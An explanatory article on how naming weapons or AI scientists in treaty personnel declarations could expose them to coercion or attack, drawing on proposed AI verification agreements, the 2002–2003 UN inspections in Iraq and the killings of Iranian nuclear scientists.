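# Security risks to scientists named on weapons or AI personnel lists

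## Personnel declarations and the risks to people named in them

In a personnel declaration, a state tells an international body who works on something that an agreement restricts, such as nuclear weapons or advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The inspectorate is the body that receives and checks the declaration, and covered personnel are the people the agreement obliges the state to declare. A named declaration identifies individuals, while a role-level declaration gives jobs and headcounts without names, such as eleven chemical engineers at one plant and four at another.

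Inspectors want such lists because secret programmes need experts, who can reveal what they know. An enemy may use the same list to choose whom to kill or recruit, and the scientists' own government may use it to decide whom to keep quiet. Scientists have faced both dangers before. Iraq's weapons scientists were under heavy pressure when Iraq gave UN inspectors a list of them in 2002, and attackers have killed a series of nuclear scientists in Iran. But an attacker may get the names from another source, so the harder question is how much a list adds to the danger these people already face.

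### What inspectors do with names

Part of the case for relying on people to verify AI agreements is that the alternatives are not ready. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of checks that states could build. The three hardware layers are security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to find ways around the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress, whereas the layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within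 a year.

A personnel list lets inspectors choose whom to interview, rather than talking to whoever the host government sends. They can pick people at random, or interview two members of the same team separately and compare their stories. This matters because, as Baker and colleagues admit, nobody knows how well interviews work. Their effectiveness depends on how well the people complicit in a violation can lie.

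A list of names also shows inspectors who has disappeared from it. If a specialist is declared one year but not the next, and has no new employer or further publications, the person may have retired or may have moved to a laboratory that the state has not declared. Inspectors cannot tell which from the list, but they know whom to ask about. A declaration that lists only roles would not reveal the departure if the laboratory had hired a replacement, because the headcount would be the same. Inspectors could still compare the stated number of staff with payrolls and occupied desks, and ask on site for whoever does a given job.

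Arms control agreements have long listed objects individually. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the ships that its signatories had to scrap. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have states register their large clusters of AI chips by location, quantity and, where available, serial number, and update the register every 90 days. A declaration that names people identifies them roughly as a serial number identifies a chip, but people can be threatened through their families, and most of the problems with such declarations come from that difference.

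### The example of a ban on superintelligence

The most detailed AI proposal relevant to this subject is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The paper includes a full draft agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI and restrict research into better algorithms and chips.

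Chips are expensive and a large stock of them is hard to hide, but a new approach to machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. The research ban therefore depends on oversight of researchers, which Article IX of the draft sets out. Each state would have an agency that keeps in touch with people working near the restricted topics. International checks could include interviews with researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work close to them, auditors stationed in high-risk organisations, and monitoring of researchers' employment status. The version on the book's website has inspectors monitor researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". The addition of "whereabouts" matters for security because it covers where a person is, not just where they work.

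Neither text explicitly requires states to hand over a list of names. But nobody can track where a group of people work without knowing who they are, so Article IX depends on a record of names, kept either by each state's own agency or by the inspectorate.

The two versions also differ over who would learn the names. In the book's version, an international agency conducts the interviews. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China conduct them, and a joint technical body coordinates. The findings go into reports for an Executive Council whose first members are the same two countries. Those reports must keep "as much sensitive information confidential as possible", and Scher and colleagues suggest adopting a rule used by intelligence services, that recipients may not pass on shared information without the originator's permission. A researcher who appears in a file but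 has nothing to report has only this general promise of confidentiality. Whistleblowers get stronger protection, since the book's version makes it a treaty violation to reveal their identity without authority.

MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes Article XII as acknowledging a right to conduct narrow, targeted cyber and military operations against facilities that are developing superintelligence, if other methods fail. States that use force would have to limit collateral harm, explain themselves publicly and stop once the dangerous activity stops, and the Executive Council would review their actions. The targets are facilities and hardware, and the article does not authorise attacks on researchers as such. However, a government deciding how much to declare about its staff would notice that the states receiving the information had also reserved a right to strike the places where those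 staff work.

A list could cover thousands of people or only hundreds, depending on whom it included. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the number of people critical to developing frontier models, the most capable ones, is in the hundreds. For the smaller figure they cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab. In a 2025 interview, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, Heath asked Luan how many people could plan and train a frontier model from start to finish. Luan said the number he would trust with "a giant dollar amount of compute" was "probably sub-150", and that another 500 or so would be extremely valuable to a project that already had enough of those 150.

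Luan is well placed to estimate, but the figure of 150 is one person's guess, and it covers only people Luan would trust, a narrower group than those who could do the work. It still appeals to anyone drafting a list, because 150 people are few enough to interview every year. They are also few enough for an enemy to think that removing some of them would matter. But Luan said in the same interview that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. A state that wanted to cheat could therefore train people who had never appeared in any declaration, and a state that killed the people on a list might find them replaced sooner than it expected. Researchers at Oxford have also raised doubts about monitoring people.

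As of early December 2026, no AI agreement in force requires a list of this kind. The United States and China, the two governments that MIRI would put in charge, have agreed to much less. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*) and planned talks that the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

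States have also begun to ratify a binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which had 21 signatories in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not require states to declare their researchers. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists the European Union's ratification in May 2026, but no date on which the convention takes effect for the Union.

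### Who might do harm

In this section, targeting means killing, injuring, abducting or threatening a person because of their expertise. Coercion means pressure on a person or their family, by their own state or another, to stay silent, lie, cooperate or stop work. Four kinds of actor might target or coerce people, and their starting positions are very different.

A hostile state that wants to set back a rival's programme often already knows a lot about who works on it. AI companies have published much of the roster themselves. Scher and colleagues found that the contributors credited on six leading models added up to 2,708, ranging from 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Some will have changed jobs since, but the total is more than half of the 5,000 they estimate. In weapons work, governments publish sanctions lists, which restrict a person's assets or travel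 and often give a birth date and an employer.

A personnel declaration would add people who are not credited in publications. Anthropic and xAI publish too little for their staff to be counted from their papers, and a secret weapons laboratory publishes nothing. A good list would also separate people who do the restricted work from those who are only named as authors alongside them. The list by itself would not lead an assassin to anyone, but a record of people's whereabouts might.

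The scientist's own state already knows everything on the list, but its motives change once inspectors have the name. Inspectors can then ask for an interview, which gives a government with something to hide a reason to coach the scientist, watch them or pressure them through their relatives. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the home state oversee interviews "to ensure no misconduct". This protects the researcher from a foreign interrogator, but it also puts the researcher's government in the room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes holding interviews in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety, which would do more to address the home government's presence than the risk from a foreign interrogator.

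Foreign intelligence services may want to capture or recruit a scientist rather than kill them. At the end of the Second World War, Britain and the United States ran the Alsos Mission to capture German nuclear scientists and keep them from the Soviet Union, and the United States hired German rocket engineers through what became known as Operation Paperclip. Recruiters can easily find today's AI researchers, since companies compete for them openly, but it is harder to learn who has recently lost a job or moved to work they dislike. A record of employment status would show some of this. An agreement that banned whole areas of research would put many people in that position at once.

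Governments faced this problem in 1994, when they set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work so that they would not take their skills elsewhere. But not every approach by a foreign service is harmful from the inspectorate's point of view. Baker and colleagues include human intelligence among their layers of verification, and MIRI's draft offers whistleblowers asylum. The same list would help officials persuade a scientist to reveal a hidden laboratory or to sell its secrets.

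Private attackers, meaning individuals or small groups without state backing, know the least. They can find the chief executives and head offices, but they are unlikely to know the names of several thousand engineers or to be able to steal a file from an inspectorate. A confidential list doesn't help them unless somebody publishes it, but publication would help them more than anyone else.

### Added exposure

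Since attackers know some names already, the total danger to a scientist is a poor measure of what a list does. The better measure is added exposure, the risk that a list creates beyond what attackers could do with what they already know. For any one attacker:

added exposure = *L* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Here *L* is the chance that the list leaks to that attacker, *p*₀ is the chance of an attack if it does not leak, and *p*₁ is the chance of an attack if it does.

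As an invented example, suppose a researcher faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack each year, a leaked list would triple it, and the chance that the list has leaked is 1 in 10. The leak would raise the risk by 2 in 10,000, so the added exposure is 2 in 100,000 a year. Across 5,000 covered personnel, that is one extra attack every ten years on average. If the attacker already had all the names, *p*₁ would equal *p*₀ and the added exposure would be zero, regardless of the researcher's baseline risk or how badly the inspectorate guarded its files.

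*L* also grows with time, because nobody can undo a leak. If the chance of a leak is 10 percent each year, the chance of at least one within ten years is about 65 percent. However, old lists lose value as people move on, which reduces the risk.

A leak here means any route by which the list reaches someone who would use it for an attack. The list could be stolen, or an official who receives it lawfully could pass it to colleagues in another department. When the rival government is one of the inspectors, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, *L* could be close to 1 for that government unless something in the design prevents it. Confidential handling, the rules and techniques that limit who can read a declaration and what they can learn from it, affects *L*. Leaving out names or whereabouts affects *p*₁.

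The formula also suggests that a list endangers some people more than others. In an open field such as AI, an enemy can probably already identify the people it would most like to reach, so a list adds little to their risk. It adds more for obscure colleagues, but the enemy has less reason to attack them. In a secret weapons programme, however, outsiders may never have heard of the key people, such as the designers of a hidden warhead, so a list could be very dangerous for them.

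The formula does not account for coercion by the scientist's own state. The list cannot leak to the state that wrote it or tell that state anything new, so the formula gives zero for what may be the most likely of the four harms. The danger arises when inspectors use the list as intended. They ask to speak to someone named on it, and the government acts before they can. Stronger encryption would not help, but protection for the interviewee or a way out of the country for the family might.

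### The transparency-security trade-off

Anything that makes a declaration useful to inspectors could also be useful to an attacker. This is an instance of the transparency-security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance can also help an enemy attack. In a familiar example from weapons, telling a rival exactly where the missiles are is the best way to prove how many there are, but it also does the most to help the rival destroy them.

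The balance between usefulness to inspectors and risk to the people declared varies with each detail. A headcount gives inspectors something to check and is of almost no use to an assassin. Names let inspectors follow a person from year to year, but the added risk depends on how many of the names are public. Current whereabouts would help inspectors notice a disappearance sooner, but they would help a killer more than anything else in the file. Scher and colleagues go no further than employment status in their draft, though they do not say that security was the reason.

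They acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information and that a government could misuse parts of their agreement, including the tracking of researchers, for authoritarian ends. They accept both risks because they think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would be far worse. Someone who shares that view might tolerate considerably more risk to a few thousand people. But that view would justify collecting only the details needed for inspections, and a list of names and employers may help inspectors find a hidden project nearly as well as one that also includes everyone's location.

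## Iraq, 2002–2003: the inspectors' list of names and the pressure on scientists

In Iraq, UN inspectors demanded the names of weapons scientists from a government that many Iraqis feared. The inspectors arrived in late November 2002, after four years without inspections, and left on 18 March 2003, the day before the war began. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, covered chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), led by Mohamed ElBaradei, covered nuclear weapons. UNMOVIC had inherited the files of the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), whose inspectors worked in Iraq from 1991 to 1998.

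### The powers in Resolution 1441

The Security Council passed Resolution 1441 by 15 votes to 0 on 8 November 2002. The text, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002), entitled inspectors to the names of everyone connected, now or in the past, with Iraq's ballistic missile, nuclear, biological or chemical weapons programmes, including people at the sites that developed and made the weapons. Read literally, this was so broad that it would have covered a driver who had left a missile factory in 1985.

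Inspectors could also interview anyone in private, without Iraqi observers, inside or outside Iraq. They could help interviewees travel abroad with members of their families. Otherwise, a scientist who talked freely abroad would have left relatives behind for the government to punish.

The resolution gave less protection to scientists who stayed in Iraq. It prohibited Iraq from threatening UN and IAEA personnel but had no equivalent clause for Iraqis who answered their questions. Blix and ElBaradei had to report any Iraqi interference with inspections to the Security Council. That would presumably have included threats against a witness, but a report would have given the witness little protection. The resolution also set no rules about who could read the names once Iraq had handed them over.

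Iraq was also likely to find out who the inspectors wanted to interview. A letter of 8 October 2002, which the resolution made binding on Iraq, required the Iraqi agency that dealt with inspections, the National Monitoring Directorate, to provide escorts. Their duties included helping with "communication with personnel to be interviewed", so the government could hear about an interview request as soon as the scientist did, or sooner.

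### How complete the list was

Blix asked for the names on 12 December 2002, in a letter to General Amir al-Saadi, a presidential adviser. Five days later the inspectors' spokesman in Baghdad, Hiro Ueki, said the list should run "from the top down to the level of scientists and engineers", Dawn reported. On 28 December Iraq delivered more than 500 names covering all four kinds of weapon, according to a joint press statement published by the IAEA (2002).

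Blix found the list inadequate. He told the Security Council on 27 January that Iraq had given some 400 names for its chemical, biological and missile programmes. UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500 people in them, from interviews, documents and other sources (*More Work Remains on Iraqi Disarmament, Blix Says*, 2003). Iraq had therefore named about 11 percent of the people UNSCOM knew about, and the 80 or so names it added in January raised the figure to about 14 percent. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) adds that the December list left out people Iraq had named in an earlier declaration.

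Some of the gap may have come from confusion over whom to include. UNSCOM's total covered anyone associated with the programmes, whereas Ueki had spoken of scientists and engineers. Blix said at a press conference in Baghdad on 9 February that he was still discussing with Iraq which categories of people he wanted. The UN published the transcript with his *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003).

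But confusion about categories cannot explain the chemical list. Iraq had named fewer than 132 "experts, specialists, and technicians" for the whole chemical weapons programme. UNMOVIC's database listed more than 325 people who had done weapons research or held responsible positions in production at a single site, the Muthanna State Establishment. According to a statement published by the IAEA (2003), Iraq supplied another 183 names on 14 March. That was three days before inspections ended, and it brought the total to fewer than 315, still below UNMOVIC's count for Muthanna alone.

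The nuclear list was much better. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) describes an updated list of 430 key technical staff, with their current places of work, and concludes that it covered the great majority of the essential people. The IAEA had already assembled a coherent picture of the nuclear programme by 1997, so Iraq had less to gain by leaving people out.

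In both cases the inspectors could judge the list only by comparing it with years of earlier records. A new inspectorate without such records could not have known that a list of 400 names was incomplete.

### What the inspectors gained from the names

The IAEA's clearest gain was information about Iraq's work on centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. One group did all of Iraq's centrifuge research and development between 1987 and 1991. The IAEA learned from the list and from interviews with former members that less than a third of the group's staff remained at the company that succeeded it. It concluded that the core group of experts had largely broken up.

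This was useful evidence that Iraq had not revived its programme, at a time when governments were arguing over whether it had bought aluminium tubes to build centrifuges. A declaration that gave only the number of people in each role could not have provided it. The places of work were also valuable, because inspectors could check what the people who had left were doing now. Blix had said he wanted the list partly to learn whether former weapons staff had moved to peaceful work.

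UNMOVIC used names to look for missing documents. Iraq said that it had destroyed many of its weapons in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present, and had few records to prove it. On 12 February it gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who had helped destroy chemical weapons, and similar lists for biological weapons and missiles followed. Blix said on 7 March that if Iraq knew in such detail who had destroyed the weapons, it must surely also have records of how much they had destroyed. The lists had strengthened the case for demanding more documents even before UNMOVIC interviewed anyone on them.

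The lists came too late to produce much testimony. In his *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003), written for his last appearance as UNMOVIC's chairman, Blix said inspectors had interviewed only a handful of the people involved. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) counts 31 lists of scientists, five of them covering people who had handled or destroyed banned materials. Anthrax was one of the main unresolved questions, and some of those people had helped to destroy it, but the inspectors left before they could interview them.

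### An interview at a university

On 24 December 2002, inspectors visited Baghdad's technological university and asked to speak privately to a professor who had worked in the old nuclear programme. Dawn's *UN starts questioning Iraqi scientists* (2002) gives both sides' accounts. The team met the university's president, then the heads of department and other professors, and toured the laboratories. For the interview, it picked a private office at random so nobody could have prepared the room, and used no cameras or recording equipment.

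The professor apologised and asked for someone from the National Monitoring Directorate to join them. An official came, and the meeting lasted more than an hour. Afterwards the professor told journalists that it had been cordial and that "we have nothing to hide in Iraq". Ueki confirmed that an interview had taken place but did not name the professor.

Neither account mentions a threat. The professor may have been frightened, or may just have wanted a witness to a conversation that could have consequences for his country. Either way, the government had its own official's account of everything he told the inspectors, so the precaution of choosing a room at random achieved very little.

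The professor said the inspectors had his name on a list of people they wanted to question. This cannot have been the list Blix had requested, because Iraq delivered that one four days later. The IAEA had interviewed him before the inspections stopped in 1998 and probably took his name from its own files. Iraq's list therefore added nothing to the pressure he was under that day.

The inspectors' own publicity caused difficulties over another interview that week. After the IAEA spoke to a metallurgist, Ueki issued a press statement about the interview. On 28 December he issued a clarification that named the man. He said the IAEA knew the metallurgist had played no part in Iraq's past nuclear programme, and that the earlier statement, which concerned the aluminium tubes, had not been a judgment that Iraq had a secret nuclear programme. A scientist who read this would have learned that even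 the subject of a conversation with inspectors could become international news within a day.

### Refusals and private interviews

When UNMOVIC began asking for private interviews, everyone refused. Blix reported on 27 January that all 11 people asked so far would speak only at the National Monitoring Directorate or with an Iraqi official present. The next day's press statement, published by the IAEA (2003), gave the number asked as 16. One came to the hotel where UNMOVIC wanted to interview him, but he brought an official and insisted on a witness.

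The IAEA had similar trouble. In late January, one of its teams flew by helicopter to a facility in the north to interview someone privately, with representatives of the National Monitoring Directorate on board. According to an IAEA press statement (2003), the person declined to speak alone, and the interview went ahead with a representative in the room.

UNMOVIC's running totals show how slowly this changed. The last row is the Arms Control Association's final count, and the others come from the inspectors' reports.

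| Date in 2003 | Private interviews requested | Held on UNMOVIC's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 16 | 0 |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| 18 March (withdrawal) | 54 | 14 |

By the end, about a quarter of the requests had succeeded. Iraq was far more willing to open its buildings. In the same four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and inspectors visited presidential compounds without difficulty.

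The few acceptances came at convenient moments for the government. The first three interviews took place on 6 and 7 February, according to Reuters, just before Blix and ElBaradei arrived in Baghdad for talks. All three people had previously refused. Seven more accepted in the week before Blix briefed the Security Council on 7 March. UNMOVIC also reported at the end of February that the only people who had agreed to speak without a tape recorder or an Iraqi witness were those the Iraqi side had nominated. It looks as though the government was deciding when scientists could speak alone, and partly which ones.

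Some scientists were willing to be interviewed without an official present if they could tape the conversation, but UNMOVIC refused. On 11 March it called off an interview with a chemical researcher who insisted on taping. According to a statement published by the IAEA (2003), this was the fifth interview since 28 February to fail over an interviewee's conditions, while nine had gone ahead. UN News' *As Security Council hears update of Iraq arms probe, UN monitors continue* reports that another scientist came to an appointment alone but still declined UNMOVIC's interview format.

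The inspectors objected to recordings because the government could then hear the whole conversation. But Blix had suggested in January that the people invited might want a recording as evidence that they had said nothing the authorities disliked. Without one, a scientist who spoke alone could not prove that he hadn't told inspectors about a hidden store if they searched it the following week. One private interview with a senior scientist lasted about four hours, and the inspectors' spokesman announced its length to the press (UN News, *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward*). That could easily have made a suspicious official wonder what the scientist had said.

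The IAEA was more flexible and interviewed 17 people, choosing both the people and the places. At first the interviewees insisted on having an Iraqi observer present. Later they agreed to come alone if they could tape the conversation, and eventually two spoke alone and without a recorder. The IAEA nevertheless found that most of these interviews helped it significantly to understand what Iraq could still do. An interview that the government can hear may still be useful for technical questions whose answers inspectors can check against documents and equipment, but it is much less likely to produce a confession or a tip about a secret site.

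No scientist left Iraq for an interview, so the provision for families, the best protection that Resolution 1441 offered scientists, was never tested. Blix told the Security Council on 7 March that he intended to request interviews abroad "shortly", but inspections ended ten days later. The IAEA had worked out where to hold such interviews, how to choose the people and what guarantees of asylum to offer, but had not started them. It did interview three Iraqi exiles abroad. Squassoni's *Iraq* (2003), a report for the US Congress, describes a Senate bill that proposed visas for scientists from the weapons programmes.

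### Evidence of threats

There is good evidence that Iraqi officials intimidated scientists during the earlier inspections. Blix said in his January briefing that officials had clearly intimidated some of the people UNSCOM interviewed by sitting in on interviews and interrupting. This is why inspectors were given the new right to private interviews.

Iraqis also knew about Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who defected in 1995 and revealed much about the weapons programmes. The regime later lured him back to Iraq, where gunmen killed him. His death would have been a discouraging precedent for anyone considering an interview abroad. But Kamel was a powerful insider who had changed sides, so his death does not show what would have happened to an engineer who answered an inspector's questions.

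The evidence for 2002 and 2003 is less direct. Squassoni writes that Iraq "reportedly" discouraged scientists from giving private interviews until it relented in mid-February 2003. Blix's briefings to the Security Council describe people refusing to be interviewed alone and suggest why, but report no specific threat to any of them.

The most detailed allegation came from Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, as he made the case for war to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He said that Saddam Hussein had scientists warned of serious consequences for themselves and their families if they revealed sensitive information, and that they had to sign documents accepting that disclosure was punishable by death. These claims fit the regime's general behaviour, but other parts of the speech, such as its account of mobile biological weapons laboratories, turned out to be wrong. The inspectors'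 records do not confirm that the warnings took place.

Officials may not have needed to threaten each scientist individually. After the regime fell, Blix said interviews had always been somewhat problematic because knowing what "the brutal regime wanted them to say" might influence people. In June he went further, saying the regime had cast a shadow over the credibility of "all interviews", which would include the 14 private ones.

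The inspectors could infer very little about whether Iraq was complying from a scientist's refusal to speak alone, because an honest scientist who feared the government had as much reason to ask for a witness as a dishonest one. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles, so most of the scientists who refused cannot have been protecting weapons, though it was tempting to assume so before the war.

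There is still debate about why the government obstructed inspectors if it had no weapons. The best-known explanation is that Saddam Hussein wanted his enemies to think he might have them. Another, based partly on captured Iraqi records, is that he feared for his own safety. In the late 1990s, UNSCOM's search for whoever was hiding weapons brought its inspectors close to the security organisations that protected him. He had some reason to worry, because US intelligence had used those inspections.

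The second explanation fits the late 1990s better than 2003, when Iraq let inspectors into presidential compounds. But it adds a motive for controlling interviews that is unrelated to weapons. A scientist from a weapons programme might know which security units guarded it and who commanded them, and a government that had disarmed could still want to keep that information from foreigners.

Blix expected people to speak more freely once the regime had gone. Some did, but talking remained dangerous. David Kay, who led the Iraq Survey Group, told Congress in October 2003 that many of the Iraqis his staff spoke to had reported threats and intimidation. That month he also said publicly that gunmen had shot two scientists who cooperated with the group, killing one within hours of a meeting.

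Kay's account is the strongest evidence that talking to investigators put scientists in physical danger. However, it comes from a period of widespread violence, and Kay did not link the shootings to any list of names. If the timing was not a coincidence, the attackers knew about the meeting, but they could have learned of it by watching the scientist's home, without access to anyone's files.

### Who knew about the conversation

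The danger that shaped the interviews came from the Iraqi state, and the list did not expose the scientists to it any further, since Iraq had written the list. Even if the inspectors had kept the list secret, the professor at the university would still have asked for an official to be present.

The scientists' safety depended on whether the government knew that they had been interviewed and what they had said. With an official or a tape recorder in the room, the government knew both. A scientist who gave acceptable answers was then fairly safe, but the inspectors learned only what the government was willing to let them hear. The inspectors preferred private interviews, but these left the scientist open to suspicion because the government knew about the meeting but not what the scientist had said. The scientist would have been safest if the government had never known about the meeting, but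 the inspectors usually made their requests openly and travelled with Iraqi escorts.

The small number of private interviews probably increased the risk to the scientists who gave them. UNMOVIC held 14 and the IAEA two, so if inspectors had acted on new inside information in March, officials looking for the source would have had 16 obvious suspects. Several hundred private interviews of similar length would have made a source harder to identify, and a scientist could have accepted one without appearing unusually willing to talk. But the inspectors would have needed many more people to agree.

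A complete list could even have protected an informant. Suppose somebody secretly told the inspectors to question an obscure technician. If he was on Iraq's list, the inspectors could have asked to see him along with 20 others and made the choice look routine. If Iraq had left him off, the request would have revealed that they had another source. UNSCOM's old files provided some cover, because an inspector could have found a name there, but they would not have explained an interest in someone hired after 1998.

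Keeping the names confidential would still have been worthwhile to protect the scientists from other people. The nuclear list gave the current workplaces of 430 experts, which could have helped a foreign service that wanted to recruit or kill them. The inspectors' reports mention no such attack during their four months in Iraq, but that is a short time for judging the risk.

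## Iran: the scientists who were killed compared with the lists that named them

The main danger to Iran's scientists has come from Israel, rather than from their own government as in Iraq. Israel has killed scientists with car bombs, a remote-controlled gun and air strikes. Years earlier, the UN and the United States had named some of the dead on public sanctions lists of people who worked on Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. If appearing on a public list makes an attack much more likely, the effect should be visible in Iran.

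Many of the dead had worked for the Amad Plan, the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, its Persian acronym), or both. The Amad Plan was Iran's programme to build a nuclear weapon, which Iran's leaders halted in late 2003, according to the IAEA. Its head, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, founded SPND in 2011. SPND has employed as many as 1,500 people, according to a March 2019 US announcement reproduced in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Linked to Nuclear Program*. The United States regards SPND as the direct successor to the weapons programme. Iran says its nuclear work is civilian.

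### The killings from 2010 to 2026

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four people connected with Iran's nuclear work: Masoud Alimohammadi, Majid Shahriari, Darioush Rezaeinejad and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan. Gunmen shot Rezaeinejad, and bombs killed the others. On the day Shahriari died, another bomb injured Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who recovered and became head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran the following year. *Killing the 'brain trust'*, a Washington Post investigation (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026), describes how agents on motorcycles attached magnetic bombs to scientists' cars in traffic. In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Fakhrizadeh in an ambush outside Tehran. Israel did not claim any of these attacks at the time.

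In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear scientists openly. Its 12-day war with Iran began in the early hours of 13 June, and within minutes its weapons were hitting scientists' homes in Tehran. Israel called these attacks Operation Narnia, and its military later named 11 senior scientists it had killed.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, this time with the United States attacking alongside Israel from the start. Israel's military, the IDF (2026), lists seven senior officials killed in the opening strike, which hit gatherings of defence officials in Tehran. They included Hossein Jabal Amelian, the chairman of SPND, and Reza Mozaffarinia, a former chairman. On 28 March an air strike on Borujerd killed Ali Fouladvand, SPND's head of research, and members of his family. He had survived an attack in June 2025 that killed his wife, according to Iran International's *Research chief of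 Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026).

The attacks of 2026 also reached much less prominent people. *Before winding down the war*, a CNN report by Salem and Shalev, describes the funeral of Mohammad Reza Kia, a young nuclear scientist. The reporters found little about him beyond a few research papers, a doctoral course and an inactive social media page. An Israeli security source told them that the targets included people working in laboratories and "the ranks that could replace them".

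### Why the totals for June 2025 differ

Israel's military named 11 scientists who had been killed. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that at least 14 had died. The highest figure, 19, comes from *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* by the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group that follows nuclear programmes. The paper adds eight people named in Iranian media to Israel's 11.

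The totals differ partly because Israel published the names of people it had meant to kill, whereas the Institute counted anyone Iranian media had reported as a dead scientist. The Institute's eight additional names include Tahereh Taheri, a chemical engineer who was married to one of the 11 and apparently died in the strike aimed at him. Another was an AI specialist who died after an explosion in a building opposite his home. The sources disagree about the identity of a third man. Iranian media gave a name that the Institute could match only to a specialist in international relations, while an Iranian government letter gave a similar name for a 33-year-old engineer.

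The Institute may also have counted one man twice. Israel's list includes Ali Bakouei Ketrimi, and the additional eight include an Ali Bekai Karimi, about whom Iranian media revealed almost nothing. The names could be two spellings of one Persian name. Without the possible duplicate, the wife and the AI specialist, the total would be 16.

The Institute found no evidence that any of the eight had worked for SPND or the Amad Plan, but all of Israel's 11 had some connection with SPND, and at least nine had worked on the Amad Plan. The 11 are therefore the better group to compare with sanctions lists, which were supposed to name people involved in weapons work.

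### From 100 names to about a dozen

Mekhennet and colleagues report that Israeli intelligence analysts made their own list, starting with the 100 most important nuclear scientists in Iran and cutting it to about a dozen targets. The analysts drew on decades of espionage to build a file on each man's work, movements and homes.

An Israeli commander who helped plan the killings described the process in Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026), a US television documentary made with the same reporters. His colleagues first mapped roughly 100 scientists and analysed which were the most valuable. They then developed the intelligence and weapons to reach each target, down to the individual apartment. A sanctions list might have helped with the first stage by supplying names, but it would have been of little use in the second, which required knowing where the men lived and when they would be home.

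Even those files had gaps. Israel struck the Tehran home of Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber in the first wave, but he was out, and the strike killed his 17-year-old son. Eleven days later, on the last day of the war, Israel killed Seddighi Saber at a relative's home about 200 miles from Tehran, where a resident said he had gone to mourn his son. The second strike also killed 15 civilians, four of them children. Someone had evidently learned where he was staying, which a list of scientists would show only if it included their current whereabouts. Under one version of MIRI's proposed AI agreement, inspectors would monitor people's whereabouts.

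The attacks on the scientists also killed many other people. The Post and the investigative group Bellingcat verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the strikes. Most or all of the 71 probably died, since the sources were death notices, cemetery records and coverage of funerals. The strike that killed Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, a physicist who ran a large university, hit a block of flats where many academics lived. It killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby. A microbiologist who lived three floors below told Frontline that he had lost his daughter, son-in-law and grandson. He had known Tehranchi as a physicist and university head, but not as someone who mattered to the government.

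The formula for added exposure counts attacks on covered personnel. These five strikes averaged about 14 civilian casualties per attack, so even a small increase in the chance of an attack could endanger many people who would never appear in a declaration.

### Who was on a public list

The Institute profiled all 11 men on Israel's list and mentioned UN or US sanctions against seven. Readers can check most of these sanctions listings against official texts.

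Four of the seven were among the 14 people the United States sanctioned on 22 March 2019: Mansour Asgari, Saeed Borji, Seyed Asghar Hashemitabar and Akbar Motalebizadeh. The birth years given by the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2025), match the Institute's profiles for all four. Seddighi Saber is in the U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2025) of 12 May, which identifies him as head of the SPND group that works on explosives. Abbasi-Davani was in the annex to Security Council Resolution 1747 of March 2007, and the United States sanctioned him in 2012.

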